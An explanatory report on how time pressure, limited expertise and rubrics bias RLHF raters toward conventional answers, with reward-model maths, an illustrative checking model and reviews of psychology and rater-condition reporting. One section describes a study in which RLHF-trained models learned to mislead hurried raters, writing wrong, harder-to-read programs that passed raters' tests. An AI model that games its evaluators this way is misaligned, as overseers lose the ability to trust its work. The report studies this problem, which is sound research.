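# How time pressure, limited expertise and rubrics push human raters toward conventional AI answers

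## How raters' judgements train a model, and what conventionality bias is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it where they cannot write down a formula for a good answer. The judgements come from raters, whom a developer or its contractor pays to compare or score a model's answers. Raters work under time limits, sometimes on subjects they have never studied, and follow instructions or a checklist that someone else wrote. Under those conditions, they may reward an answer for resembling answers they already know. If they prefer a familiar correct solution to an unfamiliar one that is also correct, training pushes the model towards familiar solutions.

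Developers train current models partly with RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the result. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, for example, the reward need not depend on a rater's taste. Human judgement matters where no such program exists, or where a test covers only some of what makes an answer good. Developers also use AI models for some of the judging. Lambert reports that AI preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI data these laboratories use is not public.

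### From a prompt to a preference label

The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, which may come from a real user or from a rater. A rater reads the answers and marks the better one, using written instructions about what to value. The result is a preference label, a record that a rater judged one answer better than another or gave an answer a score. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

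*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used raters' judgements to train InstructGPT, whose training method later projects copied. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, which measured how sensitive candidates were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs, rather than their knowledge of subjects such as programming or medicine. The contractors received detailed instructions for each task and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Each rater ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so it can add 36 labels to the data that all reflect one person's leanings.

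Some projects also ask raters how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. The scale had no midpoint, so a rater who found two answers equally good still had to pick one. Anthropic then reduced the ratings to a binary choice before training, as Lambert notes, so slight and strong preferences received the same label. The preferred answer can also be wrong, because raters only have to judge it better than the alternatives they are shown.

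The annotation budget, the time and pay allotted to each judgement, also shapes the label. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often pay raters per example, which gives raters a reason to cut corners. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data as ground truth, like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make these judgements under time pressure and from instructions that may be ambiguous.

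### From labels to a trained model

Nobody could pay raters to judge every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. For InstructGPT the labels covered about 33,000 prompts. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry rule. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

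P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the rule gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73.

Training uses the rule in reverse, inferring scores from raters' choices. The reward model's scores start as poor guesses. For each label, the training procedure calculates the probability those scores gave to the rater's choice, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. If raters prefer answers like A to answers like B in 73 of every 100 comparisons, the difference between the fitted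 scores settles near 1, whatever the raters' reasons.

In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. The reward model stands in for the raters, so any bias it learned from them affects every score it gives.

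The Bradley-Terry rule rests on simplifying assumptions, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says are often violated in practice. The guide lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number for each answer determines them, only the difference between two such numbers matters, and comparisons are independent of one another, with no effects from the individual rater. The last matters most here, because the formula has no term for who the rater was, how long she had, or whether she tried the code before choosing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward model as a proxy that has to infer a score from many comparisons that record only which answer was preferred.

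How well the proxy works depends on what raters have in common. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' preferences and tested them on the other raters' preferences, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%. The models had evidently learned something that raters share, and presumably much of it is good judgement. But raters who share a prejudice also agree with one another, so a high rate of agreement is no evidence that the labels are sound.

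### Two repairs of one faulty program

This report uses one example throughout. An online shop's ordering program crashes whenever an order without a delivery address reaches the dispatch step. A user asks a model to fix it, and the model gives two answers.

One repair is the standard patch, which adds a line just before the dispatch step to check whether the address is missing and, if so, ask the customer for it. The other changes the definition of an order, so that the program asks for the address at the outset and cannot create an order without one. This means the dispatch step never receives an order without an address. Suppose that both repairs are correct and pass every test, and that careful reviewers with plenty of time would call them equally good.

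Programmers write standard patches every day, and a rater with modest experience recognizes one at a glance. The restructuring is harder to judge because the rater has to trace how orders are created across the whole program, or else run it. In this report, a check is any such step a rater takes to test an answer. A valid unusual solution is one that, like the restructuring, meets the task's requirements in a way most raters would not expect.

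A biased label on this pair would look ordinary. Without running either answer, the rater marks the patch as much better, or gives it 6 out of 7 and the restructuring 4. She might comment that the patch is clean and the other answer changes too much. When the developer converts her rating into a binary label, the label records only that she preferred the patch, not her comment or the size of the gap.

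### What counts as conventionality bias

Conventionality bias means favouring the more recognizable of two approaches by more than their difference in quality warrants. As an invented example, suppose the restructuring is now better than the patch by 0.4 units of reward, but raters overrate the patch by one unit because it is familiar. The patch then leads by 0.6 units, so under the Bradley-Terry rule raters choose it about 65% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score the patch higher, even though it is the worse repair. The restructuring would have to be better by a full unit to win even half of its comparisons.

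Random errors do not favour either kind of repair. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button does so about as often against the patch as against the restructuring. Such slips make the labels noisier and shrink the measured differences, but with enough labels the better answer still comes out ahead. Bias remains however many labels are collected. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about a closely related bias, raters' preference for text to which a language model assigns high probability, and adds that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Casper and colleagues describe and criticize the standard formal model of feedback, which consists of a rater, an example and some random noise. They warn that real mistakes can be correlated across raters.

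There is evidence from judgements of harm that rater error can skew ratings in a particular direction. In *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, we would expect the averages to stay roughly the same. However, these results do not measure whether raters favour familiar solutions.

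A preference for length or flattery also biases ratings in a consistent direction, but it concerns other features of the answer. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected. The difference was consistent but modest, and length alone could not separate the two groups. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied one such feature at a time to measure how much reward models and human judges disagree about it, and traced the models' preferences to an imbalance between chosen and rejected answers in the human data. With the two repairs, a preference for length might even work against convention, because the restructuring changes more of the program and needs a longer explanation. A rater who likes long answers could choose it for that reason alone. Measuring conventionality bias therefore requires holding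 length and tone fixed, since the effects may otherwise cancel out or be mistaken for one another.

Justified preference for convention is much harder to separate from bias. Familiar code is easier for the next programmer to maintain, and a small patch is easier to review and undo. In medicine, doctors know a standard treatment's side effects and how often it fails, which they cannot yet know about a new treatment that looks equally promising. These advantages are part of quality, so a rater who gives them their proper weight is not biased. If the shop changes its programmers every year, the patch may be the better repair. Bias is any preference for convention beyond what these advantages justify, as when a rater marks the restructuring down for the maintenance trouble it will cause and then again for looking strange.

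Unfamiliarity can also be a reasonable warning sign. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews the evidence for written text. Human writing is not as predictable as a language model's most probable text, so being hard to predict is not a defect in itself. But when developers set a model to produce less probable text, incoherence increases more than novelty does, and the quality of generated text is lower when it is either very predictable or very improbable. If the same is true of code, which the review does not cover, then a rater with no time to check is sensible to bet on the patch.

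A reasonable guess can count as bias under the definition used here, because the definition compares the label with the real quality of the two answers, regardless of whether the rater's choice was reasonable. A rater who always favours the familiar answer may be right on most pairs and still be wrong on those where the unusual answer works. For many raters, this bias is probably just a result of incomplete information. They need a way to check the answers, and telling them to be more open-minded would do little.

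### Why the evidence has to come from many pairs

A single label in favour of the patch does not prove conventionality bias. The rater may have made a mistake, liked the shorter answer, or known something about the shop's staff. Even a fair rater who has to choose between two equally good repairs will pick the patch half the time.

Comparing many pairs of equal quality helps distinguish these explanations. Fair raters should choose the conventional answer about half the time. Choosing it in 6 of 10 pairs could easily be chance, but choosing it in 600 of 1,000 is very unlikely to be, since chance alone would rarely take the count much beyond 530. Random mistakes cannot produce such a surplus, and neither can a preference for longer answers if the answers in each pair are equally long. A justified preference for conventional answers is ruled out only if the measure of quality already includes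 things like ease of maintenance, and actual studies are most open to criticism on this point.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked for a pattern of this sort in existing data, using 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Ratings of overall helpfulness still tended to rise with how probable the text was under a base model, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. But equally correct answers can differ in quality, and the more probable ones may also have been clearer. Probable wording is also only a proxy for a recognizable approach, because a model could describe the restructuring in very predictable sentences.

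### Time, expertise and the form of the task

The rater's time, her expertise and the form of the rating task could each strengthen or weaken the bias. She needs enough time to check an answer and enough expertise to know what to check. Developers recruit crowd raters for their general availability, whereas expert raters have professional training or practice in the subject. The form of the task determines what the rater looks for, especially when she scores against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, that someone wrote before seeing the answers.

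Time pressure, limited expertise and rubrics act together. An expert can often check in a minute what would take a crowd rater an hour, and a rubric that lists the expected steps can steer either of them away from a repair that skips those steps. A short time limit may therefore do little harm to the judgements of experts with open instructions, but a good deal to those of crowd raters with a checklist.

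## Why a rater who cannot check an answer relies on familiarity

A rater with five minutes and no knowledge of the shop's program still has to choose between the patch, which she recognizes, and the restructuring, which she has no time to trace. Psychologists have studied for decades how recognition affects judgement, but most of their experiments measured whether people liked or believed something, whereas a rater is supposed to judge how good an answer is.

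### Repetition and liking

People tend to view something more favourably after repeated exposure to it, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Zajonc (1968) tested this in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* with twelve invented words. He told 72 participants that they were learning to pronounce a foreign language, then showed them the words and had them repeat each one aloud. Some words came up 25 times and others once or never. He varied which words each participant saw often, so that the sound of a word could not explain the result. He then said the words were Turkish adjectives and asked participants to guess, on a seven-point scale, how good or bad each meaning was. For all twelve words, participants who had seen the word more often rated it more favourably.

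The effect might have come from practice in saying the words, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that resembled Chinese, which participants only looked at. The effect appeared for all but one of the characters. He then used yearbook photographs and asked participants how much they thought they would like each man. Repetition raised the ratings of nine of the twelve men.

Ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of showings, so the first few showings raised them the most. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words, which their participants had already come across perhaps a thousand times. If the same is true of code, a rater who has seen hundreds of standard patches will like them little more after seeing another. Seeing a few restructured programs might increase her liking for them much more, because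 she has seen almost none.

Participants also rated things they had never seen slightly below the neutral midpoint. Zajonc suggested that anything new provokes some caution, which fades if nothing bad follows. In another of his experiments, with 14 participants, the skin's electrical response, a sign of arousal, weakened as words became familiar. He also cited Harrison's finding that the items one group explored most tended to be those another group liked least, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. A rater could therefore spend longer on the restructuring because it interests her and still prefer the patch.

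Outside the laboratory, things may be familiar because they are good. Zajonc compared students' liking for seven vegetables with the tonnage of each that American farms produced, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96. He pointed out that such figures cannot show whether people like what is common or farmers grow what people like. Programmers may likewise write standard patches because standard patches work. Zajonc's experiments avoid this problem because he decided how often each item appeared. However, his participants did not judge the quality of a piece of work and had almost no information besides familiarity, whereas a rater can read the answer.

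### Ease of reading and belief

Repetition may work by making things easier to take in. In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) reviewed evidence that people like what they can process easily. They argue that this ease, which they call processing fluency, feels pleasant, and that people mistake the pleasure for a response to the object itself. The website Edge, introducing a conversation with fluency researcher Adam Alter, describes fluent information as information that takes little effort to process, often because people already know something similar.

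Fluency can raise liking without any repetition. In one experiment in the review, participants saw slightly blurred pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline that flashed too briefly for them to notice. When the outline matched the picture, participants recognized the object faster and liked the picture more. In another experiment, participants studied several dot patterns, all variations on a central pattern that they weren't shown. When they later saw the central pattern, they preferred it to other new patterns and wrongly remembered having seen it before. Similarly, a standard patch that a rater has never seen can still seem familiar if it resembles the average of the many patches she has seen.

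Fluency also affects what people believe. Participants were more likely to judge a statement true when the print stood out clearly from its background, and more likely to accept a saying when it rhymed. Judging truth is closer than liking to a rater's task, because whether a repair works is a question of fact. But the clarity of the print is unrelated to a statement's truth, while a repair's familiarity is some evidence that it works. The experiments therefore show that ease can mislead people, but not how often it does so when it is partly informative.

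The effect is weaker under some conditions. In one study, participants found high-contrast circles prettier when they saw them briefly but not when they saw them for ten seconds, presumably because by then every circle was easy to see. In another, participants rated pictures while background music played. Those who were told that the music might affect their feelings no longer preferred the pictures that were easier to process. People seem to use the feeling of ease only while they believe it comes from the thing they are judging. A rater has no such reason to discount it, because the patch itself makes the reading easy.

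Ease does not always help, because it also makes faults more visible. Reber and colleagues give the example of a picture of a rotting carcass, which becomes more unpleasant as it becomes clearer. Similarly, a mistake in a familiar patch may be easier to spot than one in the restructuring. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) cites a separate body of research that links aesthetic preference to difficulty instead of ease. Musical training also affects preference, since novices prefer typical chord progressions and experts do not.

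Judging quality is also different from feeling pleasure. Reber and colleagues distinguish an artwork's beauty from its aesthetic value, which people often have to reason about. They suggest that people rely more on ease of processing when they have little motivation to think carefully, but they present this as an untested conjecture. A later review by Schwarz (2020) extends the account to judgements of popularity, trust and risk, alongside truth and beauty. Raters do consider trust and risk, but this doesn't show that fluency decides which of two working programs a rater calls better.

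### Why raters stop before they have checked

Recognition can also guide a choice without giving any pleasure. In decision research, the recognition heuristic is the rule that if you recognize only one of two options, you infer that it ranks higher on whatever you are judging. The rule works well only where good things tend to become well known. It applies only when one option is completely unknown, and a programmer will recognize parts of the restructuring, so for her the rule is more of an analogy. Still, it shows that preferring the familiar can be a reasonable way to infer which answer is likely to work.

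Raters may also satisfice, which means settling for a judgement that is good enough to submit instead of working out the best one. Survey researchers use the term for respondents who give an acceptable answer without fully thinking the question through. Payment per label and difficult tasks both encourage satisficing. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how developers use human feedback, notes that reducing an answer to a single score can be hard and poorly defined for the rater.

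Satisficing biases a rater toward conventional answers only if she stops checking early and relies on a cue that consistently favours them. A rater who wanted only to finish could always click the answer on the left, which would add noise but no preference for convention. Familiarity is a likely cue because the rater notices it before she checks anything.

### Confident answers and missed errors

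This section's clearest evidence that raters use surface cues when checking takes a lot of work is about confident wording. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crowd raters through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most of these texts came from language models that are now long out of date. One group marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement or a refusal to help. A separate group scored the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

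Refusals lowered the quality scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request lowered them much less. The raters agreed with one another less about factual errors than about refusals, which anyone can recognize without looking anything up.

Hosking and colleagues also included answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters' general impression of an answer influenced their judgement of each error, which would mean that attention alone does not prevent this kind of mistake.

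In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. The researchers then checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. Compared with this estimate, the crowd raters missed factual errors throughout, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

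Crowd raters reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without a style instruction, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers admit that their annotations are not strictly unbiased, but a small bias would not easily explain why the two groups reached opposite results.

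Assertiveness also rose with overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but it is unclear which caused which, since better answers might simply sound more confident. The researchers also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

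Quality scores rose somewhat with the complexity of the language, with a correlation of 0.53. This does not fit a simple fluency account, in which raters reward answers that are easy to read, because complex answers are presumably harder to read. Perhaps raters took technical language as a sign that the writer knew the subject. In the case of the two repairs, a restructuring explained in expert terms might then be rated higher for its difficult language. The study shows that crowd raters let style affect their judgement of facts. It did not compare familiar and unusual solutions, so extending its finding about confident wording to conventional approaches is an inference.

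### How many checks it takes to overturn familiarity

A small model shows how familiarity could decide a label even if the rater takes no pleasure in it. The model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the rater starts with some idea of how likely each repair is to be valid, based on how familiar it looks, and then applies the same checks to both. Each check that an answer passes raises the odds that it is valid:

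odds after n passed checks = prior odds × λⁿ

Odds are the probability that an answer is valid divided by the probability that it is not. The factor λ measures how informative one check is for a given rater, and equals the chance that a valid answer passes divided by the chance that an invalid one does. If valid answers always pass, the non-expert's λ of 1.5 means that two in three invalid answers pass as well. The expert's λ is 4 because she knows where such repairs usually break, so only one in four invalid answers passes her check.

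Suppose the standard patch has a prior probability of 0.8 of being valid and the restructuring 0.4. A working patch is worth 1 and a working restructuring 1.2, because the restructuring also prevents the same fault elsewhere in the program. The rater picks the answer with the higher expected value, which is its probability of being valid times its value if it works.

Two checks multiply the non-expert's odds for each answer by 2.25. Her odds for the patch rise from 4 to 9, a probability of 0.90. Her odds for the restructuring rise from 0.67 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60, which gives 0.72 when multiplied by the restructuring's value of 1.2, so she picks the patch. After the same two checks, the expert arrives at 0.98 for the patch and 1.10 for the restructuring, so she picks the restructuring.

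| Checks on each answer | Minutes | Non-expert: patch | Non-expert: restructuring | Expert: patch | Expert: restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

In the table, running one check on both answers is assumed to take two minutes, so a five-minute budget allows two checks. That is enough for the expert, but the non-expert needs five checks, which take ten minutes. Raising her budget to eight minutes would bring the two answers almost level but would not change her choice. With three minutes, even the expert has time for only one check and picks the patch.

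In this model, time determines how many checks a rater makes, and expertise determines how much she learns from each one. A rubric affects which checks count. If it awards points for tidy layout, she spends time on a check that valid and invalid answers pass about equally often, so λ is close to 1 and she learns almost nothing. A rubric can also require a line that tests for a missing address just before dispatch. The restructuring works but would fail that check.

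Choosing the patch is sensible for the non-expert because relying on familiarity protects her from many bad answers that she cannot detect. Among 1,000 pairs with these prior probabilities, if the two repairs work or fail independently, only the patch works in 480. In about 213 of those, the broken restructuring would still pass both of her checks. If she chose the restructuring whenever both answers passed, she would approve all 213 and lose 213 units of value. If she chose the patch instead, she would lose only about 107.

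The same habit distorts the dataset. Both repairs work in 320 of the 1,000 pairs, and the restructuring is worth more in all of them, but she labels the patch as better every time. Other non-experts with the same time limit would do the same, so collecting more of their labels would not help. An expert with five minutes would choose the restructuring in all 320. The expert would still approve about 30 broken restructurings, for a total loss of about 30 units.

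When both repairs have the same value, though, the restructuring never wins in the model, because it starts with lower odds and each check multiplies both odds by the same factor. More checking narrows the gap between the two probabilities but never closes it. After five checks, the expert puts both above 0.99, and a real rater would probably treat the answers as equal and choose for some other reason. But a rater who strictly followed the rule would still always pick the patch. Forcing a choice between two answers can therefore turn a tiny difference in confidence into a one-sided set of labels, which a scale with an "equally good" option would not do.

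Real checks are also less independent than those in the model. If a rater runs the program twice with similar orders, she learns little from the second run, so the non-expert might need more than five checks. Both raters in the model start with the same prior probabilities, although an expert might start out more hopeful about restructuring, or more suspicious of it.

In the model, none of the bias comes from raters liking familiar answers, so a rater who saw a trusted test showing that both repairs work would choose the restructuring in the example above. If raters also favour the patch because it is pleasant to read, some of that preference should remain after they see the test results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some raters the test results and comparing their choices with those of raters who see only the answers.

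## What short time limits do to a judgement

In the checking model, the expert switched from the patch to the restructuring when given two extra minutes. Developers rarely publish how much time real raters get. Most of the available figures come from contractors who spoke to journalists, often anonymously, about a few projects.

### Reported time limits

Some of the shortest limits concern Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. In *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported that raters could have as little as three minutes to review an answer, according to documents Bloomberg had seen. The raters worked for outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, claimed that raters could get two minutes for work that needed 15 (Fortune, 2023). Stackhouse was not a neutral source, since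 he had lost his job after complaining to Congress about the pace of work, but the three-minute figure in the documents makes his claim more plausible.

Google also told raters to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One sample answer, about Michael Jackson, dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google classed as a minor error. That may be reasonable for a question about who a singer was, but under these instructions, a rater who skipped a check was often doing what she had been told.

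The Guardian reported in September 2025 that raters on Google's AI products, who once had 30 minutes for a task, now had 15, for answers of about 500 words. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* cites a rater from the same report who felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

Google disputes what such figures imply for its models. In 2023 it replied that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and that it had other ways to promote accuracy. It also suggested that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. In 2025 a spokesperson said the raters provide outside feedback that helps Google measure how well its systems work but doesn't directly affect its algorithms or models.

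If this is right, these ratings do not train a reward model as the InstructGPT labels did. But the 2023 statement also said that rating on a sliding scale gave Google more precise feedback for improving its models. A company that measures its systems with ratings will presumably keep the versions that score well, so a bias in the ratings could still reach the product.

Accounts from 2026 describe similar pressure without giving limits in minutes. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor, whom it calls Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under such a rule, a rater who exceeds the limit because she carefully traces how the restructuring creates orders is not paid for the task.

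Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, requires its contractors to install time-tracking software that confirms they are working during the hours they bill, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Hourly pay removes one reason to hurry that payment per label creates, but a client can still limit the time for each task, as Victoria's did.

Not all of this work is rushed. A contractor called Katya in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on Mercor, spent several hours on each task in her first project. She wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. However, this is closer to writing a rubric than to judging an answer, so it is weak evidence of how long raters get to judge answers.

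### How much a rater can read

A time limit that suits a short answer may be too short for a long one. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, a rater needs about two minutes to read a 500-word answer. A 15-minute limit leaves her about 13 minutes to check it. With a three-minute limit, she could not finish reading two such answers, let alone compare them.

Developers now also need judgements of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching through files, editing a program and running it. No public source appears to give a time limit for rating an agent's work. Suppose a rater has 15 minutes to judge a 20,000-word record of what an agent did. Reading all of it would take her 83 minutes, so even if she spends the whole 15 minutes reading, she can read only 3,600 words, or 18% of the record.

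She would have to skim, and skimming probably works best when the agent does what she expects. If the agent repairs the shop's program with the standard patch, she can jump to the dispatch step and find the new line. But if it restructures the program, the changes are spread across the record, and the 18% she reads may not include the part that explains why the repair works.

### A test with three-minute and ten-minute limits

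*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge answers under time limits of this length. The study tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing the people who judge it. People judged answers that small models, all now far out of date, gave before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 raters through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.

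The other task was to write programs that solve algorithmic problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, the raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer was produced before or after the training. No rater saw the same question twice.

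To train the programming model, the researchers needed an automatic reward that resembled human judgement. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, whereas the benchmark has about 34 tests per problem, written by people with no time limit. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters. The correlation between the programs' actual correctness and the raters' verdicts was 0.49.

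Raters approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more correct. The accepted wrong answers in the table come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task, and source of the reward | Wrong judgements before training | Wrong judgements after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
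|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, raters with no time limit | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before training, the raters were wrong about the passages more than 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a rater could read about a fifth of one in three minutes. People could find answers to the questions, since the benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. This suggests that three minutes was too short, but those groups were different people doing a different task.

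Raters' judgements got worse after the model was trained, but lack of effort does not explain the decline. The passage raters used their full three minutes both before and after training. The programming raters, who had 600 seconds per program, spent an average of 540 seconds before training and 558 after, and wrote slightly more tests for the later programs. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but those from the trained model could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

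The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (the small named pieces into which programmers divide their code). Raters who could not follow the code relied on their tests and approved it when it passed, rather than marking it down as they might mark down the restructuring. So raters who can run an answer may accept one they don't understand. This helped the wrong programs here, but it would also help a valid unusual solution.

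The experiment cannot show how much the time limits mattered, because none of the raters judged the same answers without a limit. The limits were the same before and after training, so the increases in the table come from changes in the models. The largest increase in wrong judgements came from a reward based on raters who could take their time, so a model can evidently learn to mislead hurried people even when the labels used to train it were not made in a hurry.

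Wen and colleagues looked for wrong answers that raters accept, whereas conventionality bias leads raters to mark down unusual answers that are right. Their overall error rates include correct answers that raters rejected, but the study did not sort these answers by how conventional they were. The researchers also note that they did not compare raters of different ability, and that they asked only whether an answer was correct, not which of two was better.

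### What more time can and cannot fix

Short limits do not always make judgements worse. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena and colleagues, 2016) compared crowd raters' judgements of whether documents were relevant to a search topic with those of professional assessors. Limiting the time did not lower the quality of the crowd's judgements and in some cases raised it, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep raters concentrating, and they can often see at a glance whether a document is on topic, though not whether the restructuring works.

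People can judge badly even with unlimited time. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries, even with no time limit. To find an error in a summary, a reader has to compare it with the source text point by point, and people may not do this even when they have time.

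Chess offers a cleaner test because a computer can score every move. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley and colleagues (2012) had players think aloud about problems, then compared the first move each player mentioned with their final choice. The final moves were better on average. Both experts and less skilled players gained from the extra thought, on easy and hard problems.

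This design compares the same person's early and late judgements of the same problem, which Wen and colleagues did not do. But the players were choosing their own moves rather than judging someone else's, and every problem had a clear best move. A player's first idea is not necessarily the most conventional one, so the improvement might be unrelated to familiarity.

The value of an extra minute seems to depend on what the rater can learn in it. After half a minute with a document, she may have little left to learn about whether it is on topic. A chess player can use an extra minute to work through another line of play, and a programmer can use it to run the restructured program with a missing address. A rater who cannot program may gain little from a longer limit, because she would spend the extra time rereading an answer she cannot test.

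### Inconsistent and tired raters

If hurried raters go by first impressions, they may contradict themselves when they see the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two datasets of human ratings. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

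Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with an offer of help. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

The 36% figure slightly overstates the problem, because some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning as well as wording. For pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, about 29% of the ratings still differed by more than 15 points. Raters who passed the attention checks were inconsistent too. The researchers could not predict the inconsistency from raters' backgrounds or views, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

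The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also scored requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did. That leniency explains why so many majority verdicts flipped when the researchers removed the least consistent raters. The more consistent raters were not necessarily right, since a person can be consistently too strict.

Ghafouri and colleagues mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they base this on earlier research and did not measure it. Hurry might have caused some of the contradictions they found, but so might boredom, unclear instructions, or the lack of a firm opinion about, for example, how good a reply to "Hello" is. Their results don't show whether short time limits push ratings in one direction.

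A rater's condition over a whole shift may matter as much as the limit on a single task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this the rater's state, which includes her mood and attention while she works. They are mainly concerned with stress and distressing material, but their reasoning would also cover fatigue and hurry. They point out that a preference dataset averages over the states its raters were in:

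P(A preferred to B) = sum over all states of (share of labels given in that state × P(A preferred to B in that state))
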